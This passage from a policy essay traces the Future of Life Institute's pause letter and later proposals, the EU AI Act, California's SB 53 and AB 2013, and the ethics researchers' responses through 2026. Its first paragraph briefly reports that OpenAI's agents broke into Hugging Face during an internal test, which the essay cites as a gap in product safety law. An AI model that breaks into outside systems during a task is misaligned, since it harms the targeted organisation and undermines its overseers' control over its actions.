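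A limit on training therefore gives people time, as FLI said it wanted, and its value depends on how they use it. Product safety law also has a gap, because a rule that applies only when a company puts something on sale can't prevent harm during earlier testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when no customer was using a product. OpenAI can still be held liable for that under ordinary liability law.

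### What FLI wanted governments to do

*Policymaking in the Pause* also answers the complaint that FLI had no plan beyond pausing. It makes seven recommendations, several of which go further than the letter did on the same points.

Future of Life Institute staff wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, meaning that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. If a developer had authorised another business to use its model, the victim could claim the full amount from either. The proposal addresses how to divide responsibility along the chain from developer to customer, which the four researchers had left open. It also weakens a company's excuse that it could not have foreseen what its model would do.

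FLI wanted independent auditors to certify general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights. Its first example was a credit-scoring system that discriminates against an ethnic group. It also wanted national agencies to record incidents such as a wrongful arrest after a face recognition error. On these points, the policy paper was closer to the ethics researchers' concerns than the letter had been three weeks earlier.

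The recommendation on computing power came closest to the proposed pause. A company would have to complete a risk assessment before using large numbers of AI chips, cloud providers would check their customers' identities, and software built into the chips could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. These measures would begin to provide the means of verification that the letter lacked.

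The paper has much less on two of the researchers' demands. It opens with a quotation from Catelijne Muller, an adviser to the EU on AI, who complains that nobody outside the companies knows what the systems are trained on. But none of the seven recommendations would make companies publish this information, and none would protect data workers or artists. On synthetic media, FLI asked for research and standards rather than an immediate duty to label everything, although it wanted laws requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

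Kapoor and Narayanan also disagreed with FLI about LLaMA, a model that leaked in March 2023. FLI treated the leak as a security failure and wanted governments to require hidden marks in models so that developers could trace leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this kind of control had already failed, because a capable model could run on an ordinary laptop. The ethics researchers' demand for openness need not conflict with FLI's concern about leaks, because a company can describe a model's design and training data without releasing the trained parameters.

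Even if governments needed more than six months, FLI wrote, a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they laid the foundations.

### What happened to the demands

No six-month pause took place. Laboratories interrupted some of their work in 2026, but each did so on its own terms and after its own incidents. At a panel in the US Senate that April, Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether there had been a pause while people worked out how to make AI safe, and answered, "No, it has not." In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, were asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, which were still missing more than three years after the letter.

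Governments turned parts of both lists into law. The most important example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of the content it used for training, which is part of what the four researchers demanded. But the summary need not name every work, so an illustrator may not be able to tell whether a company used her drawings. Companies must also document a model's architecture, but they give the details to regulators rather than the public.

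The Act goes further on synthetic media. From August 2026, it requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, with extra time for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one. Both sides had asked for something like this, but the researchers wanted it to "always be clear" to people what they are looking at, and a mark that only software can read does not achieve that.

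FLI's proposals for oversight were about as successful. The Act relies on the European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in January 2024, to supervise general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act uses the computing power used in training to help identify those models, as FLI had suggested for a pause, but it does not cap that power. Companies can train larger models if they meet the extra duties.

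The EU rules most relevant to biased software have been slower to take effect. They cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and require companies to assess a system before selling it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Most of the leading companies are based in the United States, where California has one law that resembles part of FLI's list and another that resembles part of the researchers'. Governor Newsom signed the first, Senate Bill 53, in autumn 2025, as Akhil reported in FLI's newsletter. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers, but it does not limit training or require a licence or an independent audit.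 The second, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect the same month and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data.

Liability rules have lagged behind disclosure rules. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI, but member states have until December 2026 to apply them. The revised rules compensate people for injury and property damage, which is narrower than FLI's proposal to cover harm to communities and society. Neither California law makes developers generally liable for what their models produce.

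None of these laws sets pay or working conditions for the people who label data and filter violent material, and none gives the people the researchers listed as affected any power over what companies build. Computing power is not yet subject to mandatory control either. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to chips, and described the infrastructure behind large training runs as largely unregulated. One of them worked for the campaign group PauseAI, so they had reason to stress this gap, but neither the European Act nor the Californian laws have closed it.

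These laws show that legislators found it easier to make companies publish information than to stop them from building something or to make them pay for the results. They are not evidence that either text persuaded anyone, since, as FLI noted in its own policy paper, the draft AI Act already required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, and a California law on undisclosed bots had taken effect in 2019.

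### Whether the two sides moved closer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the first move in October 2023, when it wrote to leading members of Congress with Encode Justice, a youth organisation that had campaigned on existing harms. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), rejects "the false choice" between present harms and future threats, and begins its list of harms with algorithmic bias.

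The two organisations proposed a federal licensing system, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for discrimination and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had shown that it was fair and safe and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Their letter also asks legislators not to let industry dominate the debate and to listen to civil society, academics and the public. This request is close to the researchers' demand that more people have a say, although the researchers had been wary of academics.

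Some critics of the pause also opposed licensing. In The Verge's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute feared that it would become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies would point to their licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when something went wrong. She was criticising proposals made before the October letter, and independent evaluation would meet part of her objection. The rest depends on whether a court would accept the licence as a defence, which the letter does not address.

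The Future of Life Institute continued to address present harms in its later proposals to Congress. *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) has chapters on liability, deepfakes, and provenance and watermarking, as well as chapters on AGI and computing power.

Margaret Mitchell's position also shifted. In 2024 she signed *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi et al., 2024), a platform by Encode Justice, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both helped FLI with the pause letter. *AI 2030* does not call for a pause, but it asks for labels on AI output, public assessments of systems that affect people's rights, a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, and a global authority to limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities and monitor large-scale computing hardware. Mitchell may not have favoured every item, just as many signatories of the pause letter did not. But she signed a document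 that takes future catastrophe seriously, and its long, detailed treatment of discrimination and jobs probably made that easier.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute again called for a prohibition, this time on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the ban in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The ban might therefore never end, whereas the pause letter had asked for at least six months. It also targets systems much further off than those just above GPT-4, so it would not affect ordinary products.

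The second condition gives the public something like a veto, which partly reflects the researchers' view that powerful individuals should not settle these matters. But the statement contains no remedy for any present harm. Its own website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, and FLI's list of open letters shows 134,015. Both figures are more than twice the pause letter's total.

None of the four researchers is known to have signed it. In *Drag It All To Hell*, a podcast episode from five days after the release (Bender and Hanna, 2025), Emily Bender dismissed it as "another new pause letter" from people who were probably "feeling a little bit neglected by the media". She did not discuss the two conditions.

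The fullest overlap with the researchers' demands came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI lists among its open letters. It repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence, but it also says that AI companies must describe their systems' abilities honestly and must not form monopolies, shape the rules that govern them or use AI to escape legal responsibility. It adds that people should be able to have their personal data deleted from training sets. The preamble criticises an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity, although the researchers had accused FLI in 2023 of sharing a vision of that kind.

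The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, supported the spirit of the declaration and added a supplementary statement. The institute asked for collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research, and warned against conceding that the adoption of AI is inevitable. These positions are close to the researchers' views on labour, artists and the "preordained path". They are in the supplement because the declaration covers them only briefly. The declaration's principles do not mention bias, discrimination or the people who label data, and do not require companies to publish their training data.

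None of the four is known to have signed the declaration either, and Bender was still critical two months later. Senator Bernie Sanders's panel in April included FLI's president, Max Tegmark, who welcomed a "Bernie to Bannon coalition" against superintelligence, named after Sanders and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), the hosts and Maréchal, who works on technology policy, rejected the alliance. Maréchal thought progressives were assuming that the enemy of their enemy was their friend. Bender said neither FLI's side nor its opponents in the technology industry represented most people's interests.

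Hanna complained that Tegmark was unconcerned about the concentration of corporate power, but the declaration his institute was promoting has a section on it. Bender doubted the comparison between an AI treaty and nuclear treaties because governments would be making promises about what private companies do, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its members to control their chemical industries and admit inspectors. Her main reason for refusing was her belief that superintelligence will never exist. On that view, a ban would restrain nobody, and a senator who campaigned for one would have less time for workers.

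FLI also faced criticism from opponents of limits on the same companies that Bender wanted governments to regulate. Dawn (2026) reported that FLI was spending $8 million on advertisements in five American states, and that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed its work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.
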